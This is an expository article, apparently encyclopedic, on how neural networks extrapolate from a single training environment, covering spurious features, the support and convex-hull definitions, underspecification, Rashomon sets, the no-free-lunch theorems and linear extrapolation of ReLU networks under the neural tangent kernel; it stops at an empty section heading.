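# Extrapolation by neural networks from a single training environment

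## Training environments and two kinds of extrapolation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers for a collection of examples and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. The trained network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike the examples. Extrapolation means predicting correctly on inputs, or combinations of features, outside the region the training examples cover. This is harder when every example comes from a single set of conditions.

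An image classifier can make many more errors at locations it wasn't trained on. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same ten locations, and on pictures from nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the original locations and 41% at the new ones, although the region and species were the same and the main change was in the backgrounds. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones.

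### Distributions, features and errors

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible example (an input together with its label). The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. An environment, such as one camera location or one hospital, is a set of conditions under which data come from one fixed distribution. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution other than the training one.

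Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. ERM uses any feature that lowers this average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the trouble this can cause with a small model containing a cause $X_1$, a label $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in every environment. A fit on both variables puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$.

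$X_1$ is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, while $X_2$ is a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label changes. A spurious feature can still improve predictions. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the fit on both variables has a mean squared error of about 0.9, compared with 10 for $X_1$ alone, so ERM does better by using $X_2$ as long as conditions stay the same. But if something, such as a broken sensor, fixes $X_2$ at one million in a new environment, the fit on both variables is off by roughly 900,000, while $X_1$ alone predicts as well as before.

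Data from a single environment cannot show that $X_2$ is the feature to drop. That information has to come from a structural assumption, which is a restriction on the target function or on the process that generates the data. The assumption comes from the modeller, the architecture or earlier training rather than from the current training data. Examples are "$Y$ depends on $X_1$ only" and "the target is a quadratic polynomial".

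To measure success outside the data, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define the extrapolation error of a trained model $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), g(x))],$$

the expected loss $\ell$ against the true function $g$, where $P$ is a distribution over inputs outside the training support. The number depends on $P$, of course. A model can have a small error just past the edge of the data and an enormous one further out.

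Taken strictly, the support can be too wide a boundary. A normal distribution gives positive probability to every stretch of the number line, so the broken sensor's reading of one million technically lies inside the support, though no sample of realistic size would contain a value near it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) instead considers test points far from the training data. For most purposes, the two criteria agree.

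### Leaving the range, and breaking up a combination

Suppose a network is trained to compute $x^2$ on inputs in $[-3, 3]$ and then queried at $x = 6$, where the correct answer is 36. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran this experiment with three small networks that differed in their activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit. All three fitted the training interval almost exactly but diverged from the parabola just outside it. A network that continues in a straight line from the edge of the interval, matching the parabola's slope there of about 6, returns roughly 27 at $x = 6$.

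In the other kind of extrapolation every individual feature is familiar. Xu and colleagues mention an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Add cows that appear only on grass, and the training data fill two cells out of four:

| | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Camel** | in training | never |
| **Cow** | never | in training |

A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the ground give the same label to every training picture, but different labels to a picture of a camel in a meadow.

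This too is a case of missing support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls it the out-of-combination setting: each of the input's two parts lies in the training support on its own, but the pair does not. The pair "camel, grass" has probability zero under the training distribution, just as $x = 6$ does. Probability theory has no default for such inputs. In an example from *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021), a learner has infinitely many copies of the sequence (A, B), all labelled C, and none of (B, A). The probability of C given (B, A) is then undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by the probability of (B, A), which is zero.

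In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, *most* cows stand in green pastures, not all of them, so the unusual combinations of animal and background are rare in training instead of absent. If 90% of the cow pictures have a green background, a rule that relies on the background misses 10% of the cows in training and all of them in an environment without pastures. When no kind of input is more than $\kappa$ times as common in testing as in training, the test error is at most $\kappa$ times the training error. Here $\kappa$ is 10, so this tenfold increase is the largest possible. A model whose training error is close to zero must therefore get the unusual cows right as well. As the unusual cows become rarer, $\kappa$ grows, and if there are none in training, there is no bound.

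Describing a query differently can turn one kind of extrapolation into the other, so that a query outside the training range becomes an unseen combination of familiar parts. Netanyahu and colleagues do this by rewriting a query as a training point plus a difference. For example, the query 6 becomes the training point 3 plus a step of 3. The training data contain the point 3 and pairs of points that are 3 apart, but they never contain a step of 3 from the point 3.

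Netanyahu and colleagues say that rewriting alone is not enough. It helps when the target is a sum of a few products, each with one factor that depends on the point and another that depends on the step. The parabola has this form, since $(x' + \Delta)^2 = x'^2 + 2\Delta x' + \Delta^2$. Their theorem then bounds the test error, provided that the training data cover three cells of a two-by-two grid of points and steps and that the covered part is varied enough. The camel table has only two filled cells, so a condition like this would fail there. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies a similarly sparse design, in which the training inputs lie along the coordinate axes, as in a trial that gives each patient one of two drugs but never both.

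### Why the convex hull is a poor boundary

An older definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all (in the plane, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). Prediction inside the hull counts as interpolation and prediction outside it as extrapolation. This matches common sense for a single input variable, but it can fail even in two dimensions. If the training points form a ring, prediction at the empty centre counts as interpolation because the centre lies inside the hull.

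In high dimension, almost every new point counts as extrapolation under the convex-hull definition. A point lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds the same sum for every training point. An image has thousands of coordinates, and there are so many ways to weight them that a new image almost always exceeds every training image on at least one weighted sum. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d = 100$, that threshold is about ten trillion points.

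The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took small random subsets of the 512 features that a standard pretrained network computes for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so being there cannot be what makes a query hard. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, for data of high intrinsic dimension, the hull definition counts even ordinary prediction on fresh data from the training distribution as extrapolation.

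Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had tested for interpolation in the wrong space. He found that he could compress the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers from 128 dimensions to 8, sometimes 4, and keep the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. However, Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, reports test images outside the hull in a 64-dimensional space of learned features. Compression can also move points from outside the hull to inside it. Each corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but this property was lost when Balestriero and colleagues reduced high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions with eight popular methods.

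These results are compatible once one notices that hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates. Bend the space and a point that was inside can end up outside. Membership in the support survives any continuous change of coordinates that one can undo, which is a good reason to prefer it. (A change that one cannot undo, such as replacing a time by its hour of the day, can bring new inputs back into the support, and many structural assumptions work in this way.)

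Bonnasse-Gahot also found that with 16 dimensions, where about half of the test images lay inside the hull, distance to the nearest training example predicted errors more reliably than hull membership did. This finding seems more useful than the debate over hulls. However, his test images came from the same distribution as his training images, so the finding concerns ordinary test error and is little evidence about errors in a new environment.

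### Extrapolation as a what-if question

Mouli and Ribeiro also find the geometric picture insufficient for neural networks, which can map their inputs to almost any arrangement of points. They define extrapolation as the counterfactual question of what the label would have been if the environment had been B, given training data from environment A. In their formal model, each input starts as a hidden object in some standard form. Transformations then act on the object, and only some of them affect the label. For example, a collection of photos may contain only upright images because photographers usually hold the camera level. The counterfactual question is then what the label would have been if the photographer had turned the camera while photographing the same object.

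Under the counterfactual definition, we ask what the camel's label would be if the same animal had been standing in a meadow. The answer is obvious to a person, who knows that moving an animal does not change its species. The definition by support identifies which inputs lack data, but we need the counterfactual definition to specify the correct answer on them. The counterfactual definition also covers the thinly filled cells, where the support has not changed. To use it, however, someone must know or assume which changes leave the label the same, and this cannot be learned from desert photographs alone.

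### One environment, several, or a pool

In the single-environment setting, all training data come from one environment and the test data come from another. More data from the training environment do not supply the missing combinations. A million more pictures of camels in deserts would still include no camel on grass. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting with one training interval, or "window", and shows that infinitely many processes can agree on the window to within any fixed tolerance and diverge outside it. According to the paper, the choice of input features, output scale and model class must supply the information that other environments would provide.

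A learner can compare environments if it has data from several of them and a record of which example came from which. Bottou's *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* gives the example of detecting phone calls. In still photographs, a person near a phone is usually making a call. The association is weaker in film frames, which include the moments just before and after the call. This difference shows that nearness to a phone is a spurious feature, and invariant risk minimisation is one method that tries to exploit such differences.

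Pooled data are data from several environments mixed together without a record of which environment each example came from. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% in another's. In an equal mixture the figure is 85%, and nobody can tell from the mixture that the countries differed. Machine learning researchers often create this situation on purpose by shuffling data, which, as Bottou notes, nature does not do. The makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled the work of different writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this discarded the information about what is stable across writers.

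Pooling environments loses some information but keeps their combined support, because the support of a mixture is the union of its components' supports. If photographers in one country find camels on grass, the pooled data includes that combination even if the other countries' photos don't. To the learner, the pool is a single environment with wider support.

### The neural tangent kernel

A trained network still makes predictions outside the support of its training data, where the data do not determine the answer, and there is a theory of what very wide networks predict there. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training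 by gradient descent (the step-by-step reduction of error described above) follows a kernel method whose kernel stays fixed throughout training. This neural tangent kernel (NTK) is $K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$, where the $\theta_p$ are the parameters. It measures how far a small training step on the example $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network with the common ReLU activation gives the same predictions as kernel regression with this kernel. The formula applies to any $x$, however far from the data, so theorists can work out what such a network predicts there. The NTK is an idealisation, because real networks have finite width and their kernels change during training, so experiments have to show how well its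 predictions carry over.

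## Why data from one environment do not fix the answer outside it

A network can fail in a new environment even if it is large and was trained on many examples, as the sequence example from Mouli and Ribeiro shows. Every training example is (A, B) with the label C, so the training loss depends only on the output for (A, B). A network that outputs C for both orders has the same loss as one that outputs C for (A, B) and D for (B, A). More copies of (A, B) would not change this, and neither would more parameters, because a larger network can represent both functions at least as easily as a smaller one.

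Mouli and Ribeiro trace the problem to the "unseen-is-underspecified" hypothesis, which holds that the outcome is undetermined for any example that would be missing even from an infinitely large training set. They argue that Bayesian and frequentist statistics share this hypothesis. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which gives every possible rule a probability before any data arrive. If the prior treats the labels of (A, B) and (B, A) as independent, no number of (A, B) examples will change the probabilities for (B, A). A prior that links the two orders would give an answer, but the link would come from the prior rather than the data.

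They conclude that a model's inability to extrapolate is unrelated to its capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. Their claim covers changes that a finite group of transformations can produce, such as quarter turns of an image or reorderings of a sequence. It doesn't make the choice of model irrelevant. A model that ignores order must give (B, A) the same label as (A, B), and this is correct if order doesn't matter. Such a model succeeds because of which functions it excludes, and its size has little to do with it. (Mouli and Ribeiro's own remedy is to assume a known symmetry unless the training data contradict it.)

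### Two processes that match on the training window

With numerical inputs and noisy labels, two candidate answers may differ slightly inside the training window and enormously outside it. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can tell such candidates apart. Suppose each label equals either $P_1(x)$ or $P_2(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two processes are $\varepsilon$-observationally equivalent if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Someone who knows both curves receives $n$ examples from the window and must decide which process produced them. By their Proposition 1, every decision rule has, for at least one of the two processes, a probability of deciding correctly of at most

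$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The proof is geometric. Treat the $n$ labels as one point in $n$-dimensional space. Under $P_1$ this point scatters around one centre and under $P_2$ around another, and the typical distance between the centres is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. The best rule picks the nearer centre. It errs when the noise along the line between the centres exceeds half their distance, and the probability that this doesn't happen is the formula above. (The distance varies with the random inputs, but averaging over it cannot raise the bound.)

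Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. With 100 examples, the argument of $\Phi$ is $10 \times 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.25$, so the bound is about 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 from guessing. With 10,000 examples, the argument is 2.5 and the bound is about 0.99. If the curves differ by exactly 0.01 everywhere on the window, choosing the curve with the higher likelihood attains these bounds.

More data inside the window can therefore separate two named candidates, but others always remain. At 10,000 examples, the bound is back at 0.60 for two curves that differ by only 0.001, because a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. Some pairs don't differ at all inside the window. For example, let $P_1$ be zero everywhere, and let $P_2$ be zero up to the window's right edge $b$ and then rise in a straight line with slope $r$. Then $\varepsilon = 0$, so the bound is one half at every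 sample size, however large $r$ is. Adding such a ramp to any fitted function gives a rival that matches it perfectly on the window, and each value of $r$ gives a different rival, so every fitted function has infinitely many.

Proposition 1 is not specific to a network or a class of models. It covers every criterion computed from the window, including the training loss and cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores predictions on the rest. Restricting the class of models helps only if it removes the wrong candidate, and the window data cannot show which candidate is wrong.

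Aguilar and colleagues also tested cross-validation on data they generated from a sine curve. They compared four linear regressions, which used the sine and cosine of $x$, powers of $x$ up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, or $x$ alone. Cross-validation selected the sine-and-cosine model in 244 of 300 trials, or 81%, compared with the 25% expected from a random pick. In the other 56 trials, it selected one of the two polynomial models, which can follow a sine closely inside the window but diverge from it outside.

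The experiment does not directly test Proposition 1, because there was so little noise relative to the number of examples that the bound was close to 1 and ruled nothing out. The errors arose because polynomials fitted to the sample can closely match the true curve on the window. The test was also easy in an important respect, because the correct model was on the list.

### What a few points past the edge are worth

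When Aguilar and colleagues instead scored each model on a narrow strip just beyond the training interval, they selected the sine-and-cosine model in all 300 trials. Their Proposition 2 explains why. Suppose the strip starts at the edge $b$, has width $\delta$ and contains $n_V$ points with the same noise as before. Comparing likelihoods on the strip gives the right answer with probability exactly

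$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,\Delta_V}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta_V$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two curves at the strip's points. The formula has the same form as the bound for the window, but the relevant gap now lies outside the window, where the curves separate.

Suppose that at distance $u$ past the edge the curves differ by at least $ru$. For points spread uniformly over the strip, the average of $r^2u^2$ is $r^2\delta^2/3$, so $\Delta_V$ is at least $r\delta/\sqrt{3}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the width in their Corollary 3:

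$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon}{r}.$$

Once the strip is this wide, the gap on it is guaranteed to be at least $\varepsilon$, the largest gap allowed inside. Widening the strip further raises this guaranteed minimum and quickly reduces the number of points needed, which is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the width in the corollary is only 0.017. On a strip 0.5 wide, the gap is about 0.29, or 29 times the gap inside the window. One point on the strip is therefore more informative than 800 points inside the window, and twelve evenly spaced points on the strip give the same 0.99 success rate as 10,000 in the window. For the ramp, which has no gap inside the window, no amount of window data can replace data from the strip. Similarly, in the camel example, one correctly labelled picture of a camel on grass is enough to rule out classifying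 by the ground.

A strip of data from beyond the window moves the edge of the data outward but doesn't remove it, since another ramp could start where the strip ends. The strip also can't distinguish curves that agree on it and diverge further out. In the single-environment setting, no such data are available. One can still hold back the outermost part of the window, train on the rest and see which model best predicts the held-back part. This tests extrapolation better than ordinary cross-validation does, but using the best model further out requires assuming that what worked over a short distance will keep working.

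### Underspecification

Practitioners found the same ambiguity in networks trained for real tasks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on fresh data from the training environment. These models may behave very differently in other environments, and nothing in the procedure favors the ones that work well there.

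One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine little beyond this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second under 5%. The early data therefore do not determine the forecast, even though the form of the model is exactly right.

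Underspecification differs from the failure in Arjovsky and colleagues' example of a cause and an effect, where the model that used the spurious feature had a lower training error, so ERM favored it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and one would expect it to appear in every training run. In an underspecified problem, a good model may score just as well as the bad ones, and which one training produces can depend on chance. One way to look for underspecification is to repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that sets such things as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

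D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones. But the standard deviation was only 0.3 points on images with changed brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

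Pixelation reduced the networks' accuracy by 56 points on average. The differences between seeds are small compared with that loss, so the choice of seed explains little of it. But agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the data determine the answer. Retraining with new seeds only samples the models that a particular procedure tends to find, and a procedure with a consistent bias toward certain models can produce fifty networks that share an error.

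### Sets of equally good models

Statisticians have another name for the same multiplicity. In 2001 Leo Breiman described the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best one. Without a penalty for complexity, this is

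$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\tau) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat f) + \tau\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ the average training loss, $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss, and $\tau$ a tolerance that typically corresponds to one to three percentage points of accuracy. They find that the set is stable under small shifts in the data, so that its members remain nearly optimal. The ambiguity thus matters most when the new environment is far from the old one.

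Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied networks whose behaviour matched exactly rather than within a tolerance. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an expert taxi driver in a small simulated world. The task was to complete five trips without running out of fuel. A program checked every situation each network could reach and verified that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five trips. The researchers then tested five of these networks on longer tasks. With seven trips, their probabilities of success were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. With ten trips, all five failed every time, although the best possible driver would always have succeeded.

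A majority vote among the five networks always succeeded up to seven trips and always failed at eight. Yet Gross and colleagues found that a driver could complete all ten trips by choosing, at each moment, among the actions the five networks recommended. Choosing the right ones required a model of the longer task.

Large pretrained systems show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical parameters, so the random seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with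 the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues found mixed results when they increased the amount of data. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings multiplied the spread between seeds by 1.37. When they added 500 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had less influence on differences between demographic groups. Its influence exceeded that of an audio-compression setting in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. These results are consistent with variety mattering more than quantity, but their attempt to separate the two was inconclusive.

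If two runs of one method can differ significantly when only the random seed changes, a significant difference between single runs of two methods is weak evidence that one method is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this seed-to-seed variation to a statistical test for medical-imaging models and uses simulations to measure how much more evidence a claim of superiority then requires.

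### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

Proposition 1 may look like a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates those theorems with a person who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Any prediction method makes no errors in one of the eight possible histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half.

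The theorems depend on the assumption that all histories are equally likely, in which case oatmeal on Monday and Tuesday carries no information about Wednesday. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that making this assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same objection and proposes a preference for simple explanations instead.

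Proposition 1 does not require such an assumption. It concerns only two functions, both of which can be smooth and simple. Aguilar and colleagues give the example of the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, the standard polynomial approximation around zero. Their root-mean-square difference is 0.0016 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but about 230 between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Assuming that the target is smooth does not rule out either curve, although it is enough to avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, because nearby inputs then carry information about each other and learning inside the window becomes possible.

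A few labels from beyond the edge do separate the sine from the polynomial, whereas in a no-free-lunch world each new label would be informative only about its own input. The two results also differ in that the no-free-lunch average is one half for any sample size, as long as some inputs remain unseen, while the bound in Proposition 1 rises with $n$ unless the candidates agree completely on the window.

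### Real targets are not arbitrary

One reply to all such results is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly at random from all possible functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most one string in about 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than the string. But the researchers used trained networks to compress the real labels of many image and table datasets far below their original size.

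They also found that networks have a matching bias towards simplicity. Image classifiers learned from tables of data rearranged as pictures, even though such pictures have no spatial structure. GPT-3 and untrained language models with random parameters both gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate. If real targets are mostly simple functions and networks are biased towards them, networks should do much better than the no-free-lunch average.

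This argument makes the no-free-lunch theorems irrelevant in practice, but it answers only part of the question about extrapolation. A preference for simplicity rules out the ramp, since "zero everywhere" has a shorter description than "zero up to $b$, then a line with slope $r$". It doesn't clearly decide between the sine and the polynomial, because both have short descriptions and which is shorter can depend on the programming language. For the camels, it could even favour the wrong rule, because the colour of the ground may be easier to describe than the shape of an animal. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from a model's failure on out-of-distribution inputs.

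Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a more general reply. Many standard learning algorithms, including ERM, take as input both the data and a model, which is a set of candidate functions that somebody has chosen. One can reasonably ask only that the algorithm perform well relative to that choice. The same reasoning applies outside the training window. For example, if the target is a quadratic polynomial, three noise-free points between $-3$ and $3$ determine its value at 6, or at 6,000.

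Aguilar and colleagues prove a general version for noise-free data. If the set of candidates contains a function that equals the target everywhere, and training on the window recovers that function, then the error is zero under every test distribution. This guarantee is compatible with their impossibility result because it assumes that the chosen set contains the right continuation. Extrapolation can therefore succeed, but its success depends on an assumption that no one can fully check from the window data. Other evidence can still support that assumption well, as when a physical law has held up in many other experiments.

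## What standard networks predict outside their training data

Infinitely many functions fit the training data from one environment but differ outside it. A network's architecture and gradient descent determine which one it learns. When the inputs are a few numbers, common networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line. On images or text unlike the training data, their predictions often move towards a constant output.

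### Straight lines past the last breakpoint

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, the unit's graph is flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds such graphs together, so its output is a chain of straight segments, with a constant slope beyond the outermost breakpoint on each side.

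Suppose a network fits $x^2$ on $[-3, 3]$ with straight segments that meet the parabola at every integer from $-3$ to 3, and its slope changes only at the integers from $-2$ to 2. The last segment passes through $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 9)$, so it continues past $x = 3$ with a slope of 5. At $x = 6$ the network predicts $9 + 3 \times 5 = 24$, but the true value is 36. At $x = 10$ it predicts 44, but the true value is 100.

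Shorter segments reduce the error inside the interval but do little to reduce it outside. If the breakpoints are $h$ apart, the largest error inside the interval is $h^2/4$, and the last segment has slope $(9 - (3-h)^2)/h = 6 - h$.

| Spacing $h$ | Largest error inside | Prediction at 6 | Prediction at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 25.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 26.7 | 50.3 |
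| True value | | 36 | 100 |

From the first row to the third, the error inside the training range falls by a factor of 100, but the error at $x = 10$ only falls from 56 to about 50. It can never fall below 49, because the last slope never exceeds 6.

More data has a similar effect. Rocha and colleagues fitted the same parabola with networks of twelve hidden units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from better placement of the breakpoints. Training still did not find the best placement. In a separate set of 24 networks, the largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times that of the best possible chain with the same number of segments.

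### How soon the prediction becomes linear

Any ReLU network with finitely many units becomes linear eventually, because it has finitely many breakpoints. This argument gives no indication of how far out the last one lies, and it doesn't apply to infinitely wide networks. Xu and colleagues proved a more informative result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss. They assume the NTK regime (infinite width, suitably scaled random starting parameters and infinitesimally small training steps). Their Theorem 1 follows the prediction $f$ along a ray from the origin, through the points $tv$ for a fixed direction $v$ and growing $t$. For every $h > 0$,

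$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and the gap between the two sides falls below $\varepsilon$ once $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. In other words, the prediction becomes linear at rate $O(1/t)$.

Counting breakpoints roughly explains the rate. In the NTK regime, training barely moves the units' breakpoints from their random initial positions. A unit with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ has its breakpoint on the ray at $t = -b/(w \cdot v)$. Only units with breakpoints beyond $t$ can still bend the prediction farther out. If $w \cdot v$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables, the share of such units is about $1/(\pi t)$, or 3% at $t = 10$ and 0.3% at $t = 100$.

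The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and on the training data, so the theorem gives the shape of the prediction but not whether it is right. A function can also be linear along every ray from the origin without being linear overall, as $|x|$ is.

To test how quickly finite networks become linear, Xu and colleagues trained networks of two or four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each, they picked 5,000 random directions and took about 100 predictions per direction, starting at the edge of the training region and going out a further ten times its radius. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. In more than 96% of cases the fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99, meaning that the line accounted for over 99% of the variation. A line fitted to $x^2$ between 1 and 11 has an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so the threshold rules out a parabola but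 not a gentler curve.

If predictions become linear this quickly, networks should fail on most curved targets. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated poorly on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. Each dataset had 20,000 training examples from a region extending 0.5 or 1 from the origin, and the test regions extended up to 10. The networks did better on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also found that ordinary ReLU networks fail to extrapolate polynomials of degree above one.

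*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) qualifies the theorem. Xu and colleagues keep the training data in place and move the test point away from the origin. Kim instead moves the training data infinitely far away and tests near the origin, and proves that the same kind of network is quadratic there. The distance between data and test point grows in both cases, but the results differ because the kernel changes when all points shift together, though not when they rotate about the origin. Practitioners usually centre their inputs on zero, so Kim's case is probably uncommon. Still, "far from the data" and "far from the origin" are not interchangeable in statements of the linear result.

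### When the straight line is correct

A straight continuation is correct if the target is linear and the data determine its slope in every direction. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues covers the target $g(x) = \beta \cdot x$. It assumes that the support of the training distribution contains a connected region, such as a cube around the origin, that every ray from the origin meets. Under this condition and the same NTK assumptions, the network's prediction converges in probability to the target at every input, however distant, as the number of examples grows.

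For a target with $d$ input variables, $2d$ examples are enough if their inputs are $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and the negative of each. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the predictions of infinitely wide networks trained on 100 such sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

Ordinary linear regression needs only $d$ independent examples, because the value of a linear function at $x$ fixes its value at $-x$. In a ReLU network, these two values can vary independently. With one input and no biases, the network's output is $ax$ for positive $x$ and $cx$ for negative $x$, and $a$ and $c$ depend on different units. Training on positive inputs alone would leave $c$ at its random starting value.

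As expected, Xu and colleagues found that extrapolation error was much larger when the training data did not cover all directions. In their experiments, they either fixed one input at 0.1 throughout training or allowed only positive or only negative values for some inputs. A training set with no camels on grass has the same kind of gap, and they suggest that such gaps are one reason spurious features harm extrapolation.

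Theorem 2 thus guarantees extrapolation from a single environment. Its structural assumption is that the target is linear, which the training data cannot confirm.

Rocha and colleagues extend the point to piecewise linear targets. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates $|x|$ with almost no error, but this kind of extrapolation requires the training data to cover every corner of the target. In their example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three teeth, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

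### Other activation functions

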